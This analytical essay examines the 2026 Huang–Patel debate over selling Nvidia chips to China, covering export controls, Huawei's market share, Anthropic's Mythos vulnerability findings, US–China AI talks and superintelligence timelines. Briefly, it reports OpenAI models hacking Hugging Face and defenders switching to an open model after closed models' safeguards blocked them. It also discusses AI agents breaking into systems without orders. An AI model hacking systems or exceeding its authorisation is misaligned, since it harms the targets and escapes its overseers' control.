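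Beijing eased its limits on buying Nvidia chips a little in the summer. According to a July report by The Information, summarised by AsiaOne, officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. Officials might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total, and they wanted companies to use Chinese processors for inference wherever possible. China would use Nvidia chips for the work its own chips do worst and keep the rest of the market for its own manufacturers, which is very close to the pattern Mowshowitz had described.

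Stan (2026) reported in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* that Nvidia had shipped its first H200s by late August but still forecast no data-centre revenue from China. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each, but by early November about 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to approve large imports. Although China could have had these chips almost at once, its government chose to wait. The stored chips' combined arithmetic speed is about two-thirds of Epoch's estimate for Huawei's entire 2026 output.

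The Chinese government was making companies go without H200s to protect its own chip industry. Someone defending Huang might instead take the delay as a sign that China really does have enough compute, but Chinese companies were paying triple for the few H200 servers on sale, so they evidently did not think so.

On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products there in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If an H200 costs $25,000–40,000, that would pay for 60,000–96,000 of them. This is consistent with several companies having 10,000 each but leaves most of the Hong Kong stockpile unexplained. Kress did not say why Nvidia had stopped or whether the halt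 was permanent. Possible reasons include Beijing's limits and the new export rules that Washington had issued the day before her statement, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

Huang can reply that American policy caused Beijing's suspicion. No government wants to depend on a supplier that Washington might cut off at any time, and Washington had changed its rules almost every year since 2022. He told Patel that the controls had forced China's AI industry to concentrate on its own designs, though he thought it was "not too late" to reverse this. The reply has some force, but by Smith's account China has been trying to make its own chips for more than a decade, so the controls cannot have created that goal. They may instead have changed the behaviour of private companies, which had been happy to buy Nvidia's chips whatever the government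 wanted.

### Who replaced Nvidia?

The market research company IDC counts the AI cards that manufacturers ship in China. The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* gives IDC's figures for 2025, and TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives the shares for the first half of 2026. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives the numbers of cards for 2026 in *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). The 2026 totals for T-Head and the whole market are calculated from the shares.

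| Manufacturer | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.2 million cards (55%) | 678,000 (34%) |
| Huawei | 812,000 (20%) | 572,000 (28%) |
| T-Head, owned by Alibaba | 265,000 (7%) | About 140,000 (7%) |
| Whole market | About 4 million | About 2 million |

These figures allow a rough test of whether Huawei replaces the chips that Nvidia does not sell. Nvidia shipped 44% fewer cards than in the first half of 2025, a drop of about 530,000. Huawei's shipments rose from more than 300,000 to 572,000, a gain of at most about 270,000, so Huawei made up at most about half of Nvidia's drop. Most other Chinese makers also shipped more, which narrowed the remaining gap. But the market's total of 2 million cards in six months only matched the average rate for 2025, even though Chinese demand for AI was rising quickly.

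The test is limited because cards differ greatly in power and IDC did not say which Nvidia products it counted. They cannot have been mainly licensed H200s, since Nvidia only began shipping those in the summer. The uncertainty about products also makes it hard to compare IDC's 34% with other accounts of Nvidia's position. Nvidia said in its annual filing, quoted by Tom's Hardware, that it was "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market. Analysts at Bernstein expected its share to fall from 66% in 2024 to about 8% in the coming years.

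Huawei is gaining customers. It expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, based on existing orders for the Ascend 950PR, according to a Financial Times report covered in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). A company with a full order book does not need to cut production when a competitor sells more, which supports Mowshowitz's view that Nvidia's sales would displace very little.

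By July, Chinese manufacturers had more than half of the domestic AI chip market, but Nvidia still dominated the training of the most advanced models, according to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) in the trade publication DIGITIMES.

Chinese companies have found another way to buy from Nvidia. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with the American rules. The order's list price is over $35 billion, according to AsiaOne, nearly three times what Huawei expects to earn from AI chips this year. The cards have not yet been delivered, and Beijing could still interfere. But the order is strong evidence for Huang's claim that Chinese companies want to stay with Nvidia.

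The same order weakens his case against the controls. Huang's argument depends on how many developers use Nvidia's chips, while Patel's depends on how much compute those chips provide. Developers can write CUDA programs on a modest card, so if weaker cards keep Chinese programmers on CUDA, America can get much of the benefit Huang describes without selling China its most powerful chips. It would not get all of that benefit, because laboratories tune their largest models for the big clusters that train and run them, and graphics cards cannot replace those clusters.

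### Do Chinese models bring Chinese chips with them?

DeepSeek has already produced part of the outcome Huang called "horrible" by optimising its V4 model for Huawei's Ascend chips and for CANN, Huawei's equivalent of CUDA. The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China’s AI Chip Market* reports that demand for Huawei's chips then accelerated, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. This is the mechanism Huang described, in which a popular model increases demand for the hardware it was tuned for. But all three customers are Chinese, and they had few other chips to choose from.

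Huang was right that companies outside China would build on Chinese models, even in the United States. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, has said that the company relies a lot on Qwen, a family of open models from Alibaba.

His argument also depends on those companies buying Chinese chips, and there is little evidence that they will. An American company can run an open Chinese model on Nvidia's chips. Sacks had said that Huawei data centres would appear abroad if America failed to make the right deals, and in April Mowshowitz asked where they all were. Huawei can't yet meet demand at home, so it has few chips to sell abroad.

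Huawei may be preparing for sales abroad, though. The reader who wrote about Moore Threads also said that Huawei has trained 50,000 engineers in Malaysia and 27,000 in Egypt, and runs 79 training academies across Africa and South-East Asia. If those figures are right, Huawei is trying to build a large group of developers before it makes most of its sales, as Nvidia did with CUDA. But an engineer who has taken a Huawei course can still choose Nvidia's chips if they are faster or cheaper to run.

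Patel doubted that Chinese models could shut Nvidia out for long. He said Nvidia's excellent programmers could adapt an open model or use it to train another one better suited to Nvidia's chips. Huang replied that AI is about more than that kind of optimisation and said, "We're going to do our best," but he did not explain why Nvidia's efforts would fail.

### Did the controls speed up China's chip industry?

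Huang said they had, pointing out that Huawei had just had a record year and that a group of Chinese chip companies had gone public. Later figures are consistent with this. Of the 11 Chinese manufacturers that IDC tracks, nine shipped more cards in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, according to 凤凰网. It attributes Nvidia's decline to American controls and growing local competition. China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026) also names Beijing's promotion of Chinese chips and its approval requirement for imports as causes.

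A February paper from the think tank Brookings, *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026), takes a similar view of the risk. It argues that strict controls may fail to hold China back while needlessly shutting American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market. The paper also relied on a belief that AI progress had levelled off, which the rest of 2026 proved wrong. Its warning about suppliers doesn't depend on that belief, because an American company can lose a market for good whether AI is advancing quickly or slowly.

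The controls have plainly given Chinese chipmakers more customers, but their effect on the quality of Chinese chips differs between software and manufacturing. Huang's claim is very plausible for software, which improves when many people use it and report its faults. DeepSeek has now published the code it uses to run its service on Ascend chips, so other companies can build on it. Without the controls, DeepSeek would have had much less reason to do that work.

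Making chips requires machines that China cannot get with money alone. Extra orders would not get Huawei EUV equipment, and in 2026 a shortage of memory limited its output more than a lack of buyers did. ChinaTalk calls the Chinese chip factories' dependence on American tools "the single most important lever" the United States has. Extra revenue helps pay for the long effort to replace those tools, but Beijing was already funding it and had strong reasons to continue.

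Mowshowitz thinks selling chips could speed up China's progress towards self-sufficiency. Engineers use AI to design chips and chipmaking machines, so more compute would help China improve both. He considers it "highly plausible" that holding chips back will help America in the chip market in the long run. He doesn't estimate the size of this effect, so it is hard to weigh against the customers that the controls have given Huawei.

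Smith suggests that the controls could also hurt Chinese chipmakers through something like "Galapagos syndrome", in which an isolated industry develops products that suit its home market but sell badly elsewhere. If Chinese AI companies bought only Chinese chips, he writes, chipmakers might design for those customers alone, which could limit the Chinese industry's size and preserve the advantage of American and allied companies.

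China's home market, which Huang put at about 40% of the world's technology industry, is so large that isolation might not hold its chipmakers back very much. Open models also give China's industry a link to other countries that most isolated industries lack, because foreign companies already download software that Chinese developers have begun to tune for Chinese chips. Smith described the syndrome only as a possibility, and noted in the same post that Chinese companies were still buying from both Huawei and Nvidia. Neither his prediction nor Huang's will get a proper test until Huawei makes enough chips to fill its Chinese orders and has a substantial number left to export.

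## Would more computing power make China more dangerous?

Patel argued that American laboratories, with more compute, will build models capable of dangerous cyberattacks before Chinese laboratories do, which gives software makers time to fix flaws. He also argued that once China has a comparable model, its compute will limit how many copies can attack at once. A head start of a few months helps only if software makers use it, but the limit on copies matters even if Chinese models catch up completely.

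### The head start after Mythos

Patel described the head start as a month or so in which Anthropic would hold Mythos back while American companies patched their software. In the post that Mowshowitz quoted, Wildeford wrote that the whole point of the controls is to keep a lead through a critical window, "even 12-18 months".

Anthropic also said it wanted to give defenders "a head start". By 22 May, it and about 50 partners had used Mythos to find more than ten thousand serious software flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier.

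Fixing the flaws was much slower than finding them. Someone has to confirm that a flaw is real and report it, the software's maintainers have to write a patch, and attackers can exploit the flaw until users install the patch. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and by May they had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic explained that maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, that its count probably missed some patches, and that maintainers were overloaded. Some had asked it to report flaws more slowly.

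By November, the 90 days had run out for the early reports, but the record had barely improved. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) covers an analysis by Patrick Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck. Anthropic's public list contained 5,276 flaws, excluding duplicates and withdrawn reports. Maintainers had fixed 217 and had reports of another 4,866. At the average rate since April, about 31 fixes a month, they would need 13 years to fix the rest.

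That calculation is too pessimistic, because many of the reports may be wrong. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities. The public list also omits much of the project. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the list covers only open-source software, so it never includes flaws that Microsoft or Cisco quietly fix in their own products.

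The head start therefore seems to have helped companies that can repair their own code far more than volunteers. More time alone would not solve the volunteers' problem. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported more than 29,000 possible flaws, of which people had checked about 6,000.

Attackers have made little visible use of the delay. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, only two of which are known to have been exploited. This could mean that holding Mythos back worked, or that the danger was less urgent than Anthropic believed.

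The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. Anthropic accepts that many public models can find large numbers of flaws, but says they are worse at finding the most sophisticated ones and at exploiting them. It cites Britain's AI Security Institute, which reported that Mythos was the first model to complete both of its simulated multi-step attacks. If Schneier is right, Patel's best example of an American head start is much weaker, though a later model could provide a better one.

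A lead over China also protects defenders only while the leading companies hold their models back. In May, Anthropic expected many companies to develop models like Mythos soon, and said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. If an American competitor released such a model carelessly, attackers everywhere could use it, no matter how few chips China had.

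### A million hackers or a thousand

Copies of a model can work separately, so an attacker with twice the compute can attack roughly twice as many organisations at once. ChinaTalk's Schneider thought Patel was right about this, and Wildeford complained that Huang had dodged the point entirely.

Patel exaggerated what chip sales could do, though. Going from a thousand hackers to a million is a thousandfold increase, but he put America's whole advantage in compute at about ten times. Even the three million H200s in the Council on Foreign Relations' calculation would give China only about four times as much new compute in 2026 as Huawei's output alone. By that measure, sales would turn a thousand hackers into four thousand, which is still a serious increase.

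The extra chips might not go to hackers. A government that prioritised cyberattacks could reserve chips for them first and leave later purchases to companies that run chatbots and write software. Huang did not make this argument, but it is probably the best defence of his view that China already has what it needs for an attack.

More copies would also help more with some parts of an attack than others. Hackers who search the same program will often find the same flaws, and Anthropic had marked more than a fifth of the entries on its public list as duplicates. But when attackers break into thousands of separate networks, each one is new work. Extra compute would therefore be most useful to an attacker who already knew of a flaw and wanted to exploit it widely before anyone installed the patch.

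**Defenders can use AI too.** Huang said he was delighted that AI could find so many bugs, since "that's what AI is supposed to do". He expected thousands of AI agents to watch over each important agent and keep it secure. He argued that the people building these defences need open models, many of which come from China. Mowshowitz replied that agents are already running with nobody watching them, and dismissed most of Huang's other points as irrelevant.

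An incident later that summer gave Huang's argument some support. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models. According to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), Hugging Face's chief executive told the UN Security Council that his team first tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the work, so it used an open Chinese model instead.

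Open models can help defenders, but attackers can download the same ones. The incident is also a poor argument for selling China more chips, because the model Hugging Face used already existed.

### Is there a threshold?

Huang believed that the danger depends on China passing a threshold of computing power, which it did long ago, so further sales would make no difference to security. Patel argued that the danger grows with every chip, which would mean that each sale makes China at least slightly more dangerous.

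Both descriptions are partly right. Training a particular model takes a certain number of operations, which China either can or cannot complete in a reasonable time, but extra chips would still let it finish sooner. On the assumptions used earlier, Huawei's Horinger site would need almost five months for a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations. Another 81,000 H200s would roughly double the site's speed and shorten the run by about ten weeks, which is longer than the month Patel had in mind for patching. The actual saving could be larger or smaller, because laboratories also need compute for experiments before the final run.

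The compute needed for a dangerous model also changes over time. Better algorithms lower the amount needed for a model like Mythos, but its successors may need more.

Once a model exists, there is no obvious point at which running more copies stops being useful. Schneider thinks this is as true of armies as of companies. He cites the Jevons paradox, in which people often use more of a resource as they learn to use it more efficiently, because it becomes worth using for more things. More efficient AI could therefore increase a military's demand for compute.

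The disagreement explains why Huang kept accusing Patel of going to extremes. Huang's complaint would be fair if a small amount of compute were enough to do all the damage, because the controls would then have to keep China below that amount. Patel was arguing that it is better for China to have less compute than more, which does not require it to have none.

Patel asked how building the world's models on American technology would prevent attacks by a more capable China. Huang said, "There's no guarantee either way." This is true, but a policy can be worthwhile without a guarantee if it makes an attack less likely or less damaging.

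### Are chips like enriched uranium?

Huang said that the United States would stay ahead anyway. Patel returned to his uranium comparison, replying that a large nuclear arsenal had not made America willing to send enriched uranium abroad. He had acknowledged, though, that AI is "not a nuclear weapon".

Huang's objection that China can make its own chips shows only that withholding compute may not work, not that compute is harmless. The production figures also show that China can't make as many chips as it wants, which weakens the objection.

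The uranium comparison has other weaknesses. A bomb needs a minimum amount of highly enriched uranium, so the comparison fits Huang's view that danger begins at a threshold, which Patel doesn't share. The United States also exports the less enriched uranium that power stations use, under agreements that let inspectors check what happens to it. The comparison therefore supports licensed sales with inspections as much as it supports a ban.

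Chips are harder to inspect, however. Inspectors can measure how far someone has enriched uranium, and reactor fuel needs more processing before it can be used in a bomb. The same chip can run a shopping website and then search for software flaws without any physical change. The January rule relies on the exporter to certify who the buyer is, which is a much weaker check.

### Could an agreement with China do the job?

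Huang's remedy was dialogue about what nobody should use AI for, and he thought treating China as an enemy made that harder. Mowshowitz also wanted talks, but not as a replacement for the export controls.

Mowshowitz said that verifying an agreement on how AI is used would require companies at least to restrict and monitor every request that outside users send to their models, and even that assumes the companies want to prevent attacks. Companies can't monitor the use of an open model this way, because users run it on their own machines. He allowed that an agreement on how to use a technology can work when very few parties have the technology, as with nuclear weapons, but any number of parties can have an open model.

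Schneider called Huang's proposal "willfully naïve". He recalled that President Obama had tried to negotiate limits on hacking with Xi at Sunnylands in California, and said the truce lasted "maybe three months". He added that Chinese hackers have more recently got into American power grids, water utilities, ports and pipelines.

Obama and Xi met at Sunnylands in June 2013, but they announced their cyber agreement in Washington in September 2015. Both governments promised not to steal companies' secrets to give their own firms a commercial advantage, but they did not promise to stop ordinary spying or to stay out of each other's infrastructure. The break-ins at power grids and pipelines are therefore better evidence that the agreement was too narrow than that China broke it. How long the promise about trade secrets lasted is a separate question, and three months is Schneider's own estimate.

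Even a narrow agreement could be useful if each side could check that the other was keeping it. Amodei, whom Huang was attacking for supporting the controls, proposed working toward that in stages when he addressed the Security Council in September. According to Roytburg, he wanted to start with something every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then develop ways to verify one another's commitments, followed by a worldwide alert system. Amodei evidently saw no conflict between talking to China and refusing to sell it chips.

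### What the talks of 2026 produced

Trump and Xi discussed limits on AI in Beijing in May, a month after the interview, but signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026).

In September, China's commerce ministry said that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI, after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said the United States had proposed a way for each government to notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reported that Washington had announced both the dialogue and a channel for incidents. China's written summary of the summit was vaguer, describing the two sides as able to continue the dialogue and jointly prevent misuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*).

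An incident channel might keep an accident from becoming a crisis. If an AI agent in one country broke into a system in the other without anyone ordering it to, a quick warning could help the victim and make retaliation less likely. The channel would do very little about an attack a government had planned, because that government would have no reason to report it.

In public, Trump suggested the opposite. Two days before the summit, he told the UN that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of the summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that America's guardrail was the Department of Justice.

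The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent then told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026), found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

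Even if both sides keep this promise, it does not cover the danger Patel described, because a human would still be involved if a Chinese officer ordered an attack by a million copies of a model. Bessent still saw a need to stay ahead. In the same interview, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he called a technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were already using in cyberattacks.

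The talks also weaken Huang's suggestion that the controls hinder dialogue, since the Commerce Department tightened them only three days before the Shenzhen meeting. But China does want something in return for cooperating. Roytburg reported that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September. Washington could in principle offer chips in exchange for commitments that inspectors can check, but Huang did not propose this, and neither government has announced such a deal.

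### Would a lead in AI prevent a war over Taiwan?

Schneider agrees with Patel about the hackers but suspects that cyberattacks are a "shiny object" that draws too much attention. He wrote that even a much later version of Mythos could not keep the Strait of Hormuz open. He also thinks the advantage of being first doesn't last long in software. A new weapon does the most damage when it first appears, before the other side adapts. Against AI hackers, armed forces can disconnect important systems from the internet, divide up their networks and use wired communications.

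This makes an American lead less valuable, but it also makes it less alarming if China reaches a capability first. The argument applies better to armies than to everyone else. A hospital or water company cannot easily cut itself off, and the slow patching after Mythos suggests that many civilian defenders adapt slowly even when warned.

Schneider credits AI with helping the United States choose targets and organise supplies during its air campaign over Iran. But he points to Ukraine as proof that armies still need enormous quantities of weapons. He argues that until robots can build robot armies, America will have to deter China partly by making more weapons.

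Smith's January case for deterrence relies more on technology. He and Schneider both worry about America's ability to manufacture weapons, but Smith expects a lead in AI to make China's leaders hesitate even if its military uses are still unclear. They would have to consider the "lurking possibility" that it could defeat them.

Uncertainty can make leaders cautious, but they can also easily underestimate a threat that nobody can describe. If China's leaders believed that America's lead would soon become decisive, they might attack before it did. Smith's argument is strongest if the lead is large enough to worry them but not so large that waiting looks hopeless.

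The reader who defended Huang under Mowshowitz's post drew the opposite conclusion, that buying chips made in Taiwan gives China a reason not to attack. The reader expected an invasion to shut down TSMC's factories, because ASML could disable the machines remotely even if nobody destroyed them. The reader also thought this was Huang's real reason for wanting to sell and that he couldn't say so in public, but nothing Huang told Patel confirms this.

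Smith is concerned with China's chances of winning a war, while the reader is concerned with what China would lose even if it won. Selling chips might make Chinese forces more capable and also give China more to lose, so the result depends on which effect is larger. Under a complete ban, destroying TSMC's factories would hurt America's AI industry much more than China's, which is awkward for supporters of the controls.

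A practical weakness in the reader's argument is that chips keep working for years after delivery, so China could buy a large stock and then attack. Sales would deter a war only if China needed a steady supply of new chips, and Beijing has been trying to avoid that dependence, as the H200s left waiting in Hong Kong show.

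## Does the verdict depend on expecting superintelligence soon?

Sriram Krishnan, then the senior White House policy adviser on AI, thought people's reactions to the interview depended on whether they expected the leading laboratories to build superintelligence within a few years. He thought those who did would probably sympathise with Patel, and those who didn't, with Huang. He also mentioned two steps towards superintelligence: AI that improves itself, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all mental work as well as people can. He asked to hear from anyone who didn't fit the pattern. According to the South China Morning Post's *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position* (2026), he was about to leave the job in June.

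Krishnan's prediction was about people, and it could be right even if the arguments do not depend on superintelligence. People who expect superintelligence soon may agree about the debate because they read the same writers and share other opinions. Mowshowitz used a better test when he set that expectation aside and looked at which of Huang's arguments became stronger.

### Mowshowitz's three cases

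Mowshowitz agreed that expecting superintelligence soon strongly affects how people see the debate, but he thought Huang was wrong either way.

**If powerful AI is plausible within about ten years**, Mowshowitz thinks all of Huang's arguments fail. He allows that other arguments against the controls might have some merit, but calls them "galaxy brain takes", meaning they are too clever to trust. Many people accept that condition, because it requires only that such AI be plausible, not likely.

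**Superintelligence is not plausible until later than that, or ever.** Mowshowitz thinks listeners who believe this should be "more receptive" to Huang but still reject his case. He does not say which arguments they should be more receptive to, but it is probably the one about long-term market share. He expects compute to still matter after the chip shortage ends. He also expects chipmakers to earn very little from AI compared with the companies that build and use models, so he thinks Huang is protecting the wrong layer of the industry. This expectation about earnings is also a forecast, and Nvidia's enormous profits do not yet support it.

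Mowshowitz accepts that Huang's arguments are strong, but only for someone who expects no AGI and thinks it matters little who has the compute or whose models and applications people use. In that case, America might as well sell the chips and take the money. He replies that anyone who believes this should be betting against Nvidia's shares, and that Mythos and the latest coding tools have already ruled this case out.

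The remark about shares is weak because someone could expect AI chips to be like smartphones, which have made fortunes for their manufacturers without giving any country much of a strategic advantage. Mowshowitz's point about existing tools is stronger because it relies on what AI can already do.

Dean Ball made a narrower version of that point. According to Mowshowitz, Ball argued that people can reject Huang's case without believing in AGI, as long as they accept that AI has important strategic effects, which Mythos had already shown. His argument relies on an existing model rather than a forecast, although security researchers have since disputed how exceptional Mythos was. It is a good reply to anyone who thinks compute has no strategic value, but it shows only that selling chips carries some security risk. Huang could still argue that the benefits outweigh that risk.

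Smith reached a similar verdict on Huang by looking at Nvidia's prices and the military value of a lead in AI. Neither argument depends on superintelligence, though Smith believes it already exists. He said so in an article that Asia Times republished before the debate, and in another post he called it "certainly here" and added that the world "remains much the same". He uses the term for machines that already beat people at many mental tasks and are catching up on the rest.

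Krishnan's test would therefore count Smith as a believer, even though Smith has seen little of the upheaval most believers expect. For export controls, the label matters less than whether a lead of a year or two could give one country a permanent advantage.

### If superintelligence is far off

In February, two months before the interview, Brookings argued that whether to sell chips to China depends on whether one expects superintelligence soon. It cited Chris Miller, who wrote a history of the chip industry, to explain the 2022 export controls. According to Miller, the White House's National Security Council had concluded that advanced chips would drive progress in AI, because models kept improving as developers used more data and compute. After ChatGPT appeared, superintelligence seemed only a few years away. If the controls could delay China for that long, American companies would reach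 it first and America would gain a permanent advantage.

Brookings thought this reasoning no longer held because progress had slowed and the leading models had become hard to tell apart. Without the prospect of superintelligence, it gave more weight to the harm to American suppliers. But it did not go as far as Huang: it supported licensing the H200 under the January conditions and did not call for sales of Blackwell.

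Brookings took its main question from *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay by Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman. Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser when the controls began, and Feldman had built AI systems for the government. They ask whether AI will progress to superintelligence or level off, whether breakthroughs will be easy or hard to copy, and whether China is racing to build the best models. Two answers to each question make eight possible worlds. The table shows what Sullivan and Feldman say about export controls in the four where China is racing.

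| | Catching up is hard | Catching up is easy |
|---|---|---|
| **Superintelligence is achievable** | Tighten controls "to the limits of enforceability" | Chip controls are useless if China has its own supply of compute; otherwise they can buy time |
| **Superintelligence is not achievable** | Controls are still valuable for slowing China | Controls offer less benefit and could, in extreme cases, do harm |

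Sullivan and Feldman therefore think controls can be worth having without superintelligence, as long as China finds it hard to catch up. Brookings reported only their advice for the top-left world, where superintelligence arrives and catching up is hard. If AI levelled off, the United States would move down the table, but Brookings also needed to show that China could catch up easily, which would place the United States on the right.

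It had some evidence for that. According to Brookings, GLM-5, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu, could write code about as well as American models and relied entirely on Chinese chips. But copying a model is easier than making enough chips to run it for everyone who wants it, and Huawei makes only a small fraction of the compute that Nvidia does. Sullivan himself was not persuaded that it was time to relax the controls, and told The New York Times that the decision to sell H200s was "nuts".

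### A short window or a long contest

When Patel spoke of "these few critical years", Huang asked him which years he meant. The answer matters because the controls bring most of their benefits early and most of their drawbacks late. They deny China compute now, while its factories cannot make enough. They also give Huawei customers and China a stronger reason to build its own supply, but these effects take years to lead to competitive chips.

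If the next three years decide who leads in AI, Huawei's sales in 2035 hardly matter. If the contest lasts for decades, a three-year delay is a small part of it, and Nvidia may never win back the customers it lost. A simple sum shows how the two possibilities combine:

expected benefit of the controls = p × S + (1 − p) × L

Here p is the chance that the next few years are decisive, S is the benefit of the controls if those years are decisive, and L is the benefit if the contest is long. L is negative if America loses more from giving up the Chinese market than it gains from slowing China.

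Suppose, using made-up numbers, that S is 10 and L is −1. The controls are worthwhile if p is more than about 9%. If L is −10, p has to be more than 50%. So someone can doubt that superintelligence is coming soon and still support the controls, provided the possible gain is large enough relative to the possible loss.

Mowshowitz and Brookings disagree about whether L is positive or negative. Mowshowitz thinks it is positive because the controls help America even in a long contest, partly because China could use extra compute to design better chips. For him, the date of superintelligence affects how much the controls are worth but not whether they are worth having. Brookings thinks L is negative, so the date can decide whether the controls are worth having. If Huang is right that China already has enough compute, S would be close to zero, and the date would not help Patel at all.

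The critical period doesn't have to involve superintelligence, either. In January, Smith argued for delaying a war over Taiwan by five or ten years, and that argument also supports denying China compute now, even if China catches up later.

Sullivan and Feldman advise governments to plan for the world they think most likely, then check whether a policy could be reversed and how much damage it would do if they were wrong. Neither selling chips to China nor banning the sales is easy to reverse. Chips that China has already bought will keep working for years after Washington stops issuing licences, and developers who have moved to Huawei may not come back if Washington lifts a ban.

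### Do the commentators fit Krishnan's pattern?

Some verdicts depend on expecting superintelligence soon. Mowshowitz expects superintelligence and sided with Patel, while Brookings doubted it and favoured looser controls. Peter Wildeford, who supports the controls, wrote of keeping a lead through a "critical window". Theo Bearman wanted tighter controls and cited a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that AI capabilities were doubling every four months.

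Jordan Schneider is a clear exception. In ChinaTalk, he said Patel won, though he doesn't expect AI to end armies' need for huge quantities of weapons in the next few years. He argues for limiting China's compute because of ordinary military demand for it.

Schneider also noted that Huang himself expects a lot from AI. Huang had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that it was reasonable to expect the end of disease, and that understanding "the biological machine" was "right around the corner". Schneider argued that if such discoveries were five years away, so was some "mind-blowing new weaponry". It could therefore matter a great deal who has the compute, even on Huang's own forecast.

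Ball only partly fits this pattern, because he is excited about rapid progress in AI but wanted a better case against export controls. teortaxes, who defended Huang, called him a "Singularity Kingmaker", which suggests that teortaxes also expects AI to transform the world. MBI Deep Dives found Huang unconvincing for reasons that had little to do with superintelligence.

Most of the other commentators did not say when they expected superintelligence, so their reactions don't show whether the claim is true. Krishnan's rule works best for people with firm views about the future of AI. The rule also reduces a person's reaction to sympathy for Patel's view, but a listener could easily think Patel argued better and still want to sell the chips.

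### How fast has AI moved?

Huang has already lost out by expecting too little of AI. Ball thought the most interesting moment of the interview was when Huang admitted he had not understood how much compute Anthropic would need. Ball added that the Biden officials Huang considers clueless about technology would have understood this much sooner.

Most forecasters underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, were among those who underestimated progress the most. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. The table shows three of Todd's comparisons and one from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters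 Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (AI researchers) | September 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
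| Longest software task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 (AI experts) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |

These results remove Brookings's main reason for thinking superintelligence was far away. They also make a short critical period more likely. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared actual progress with *AI 2027*, their scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence during 2027. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised that estimate to about 75%. At the 65% rate, the final rise to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. They expect it to take longer than that, because growth in computing power and research staff should slow.

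Experts still give much later dates for AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel between 20 April and 11 May, just after the interview. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The typical expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. If AGI did arrive, the typical expert expected it by 2050, with a one-in-four chance of it coming by 2039. This implies an overall chance of about 20% by 2039.

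Even that fairly cautious forecast helps Huang's case only a little. A chance of 20% or somewhat less is arguably enough to make powerful AI "plausible", which is all Mowshowitz's first case requires. It is also well above the 9% threshold in the first invented example, though far below the 50% in the other. The same experts gave AI a 70% chance of being at least as important as electricity by 2040, so it seems that few of them expect it to matter little. But electricity became important almost everywhere, and an invention that spreads that widely may not give any one country a lasting lead.

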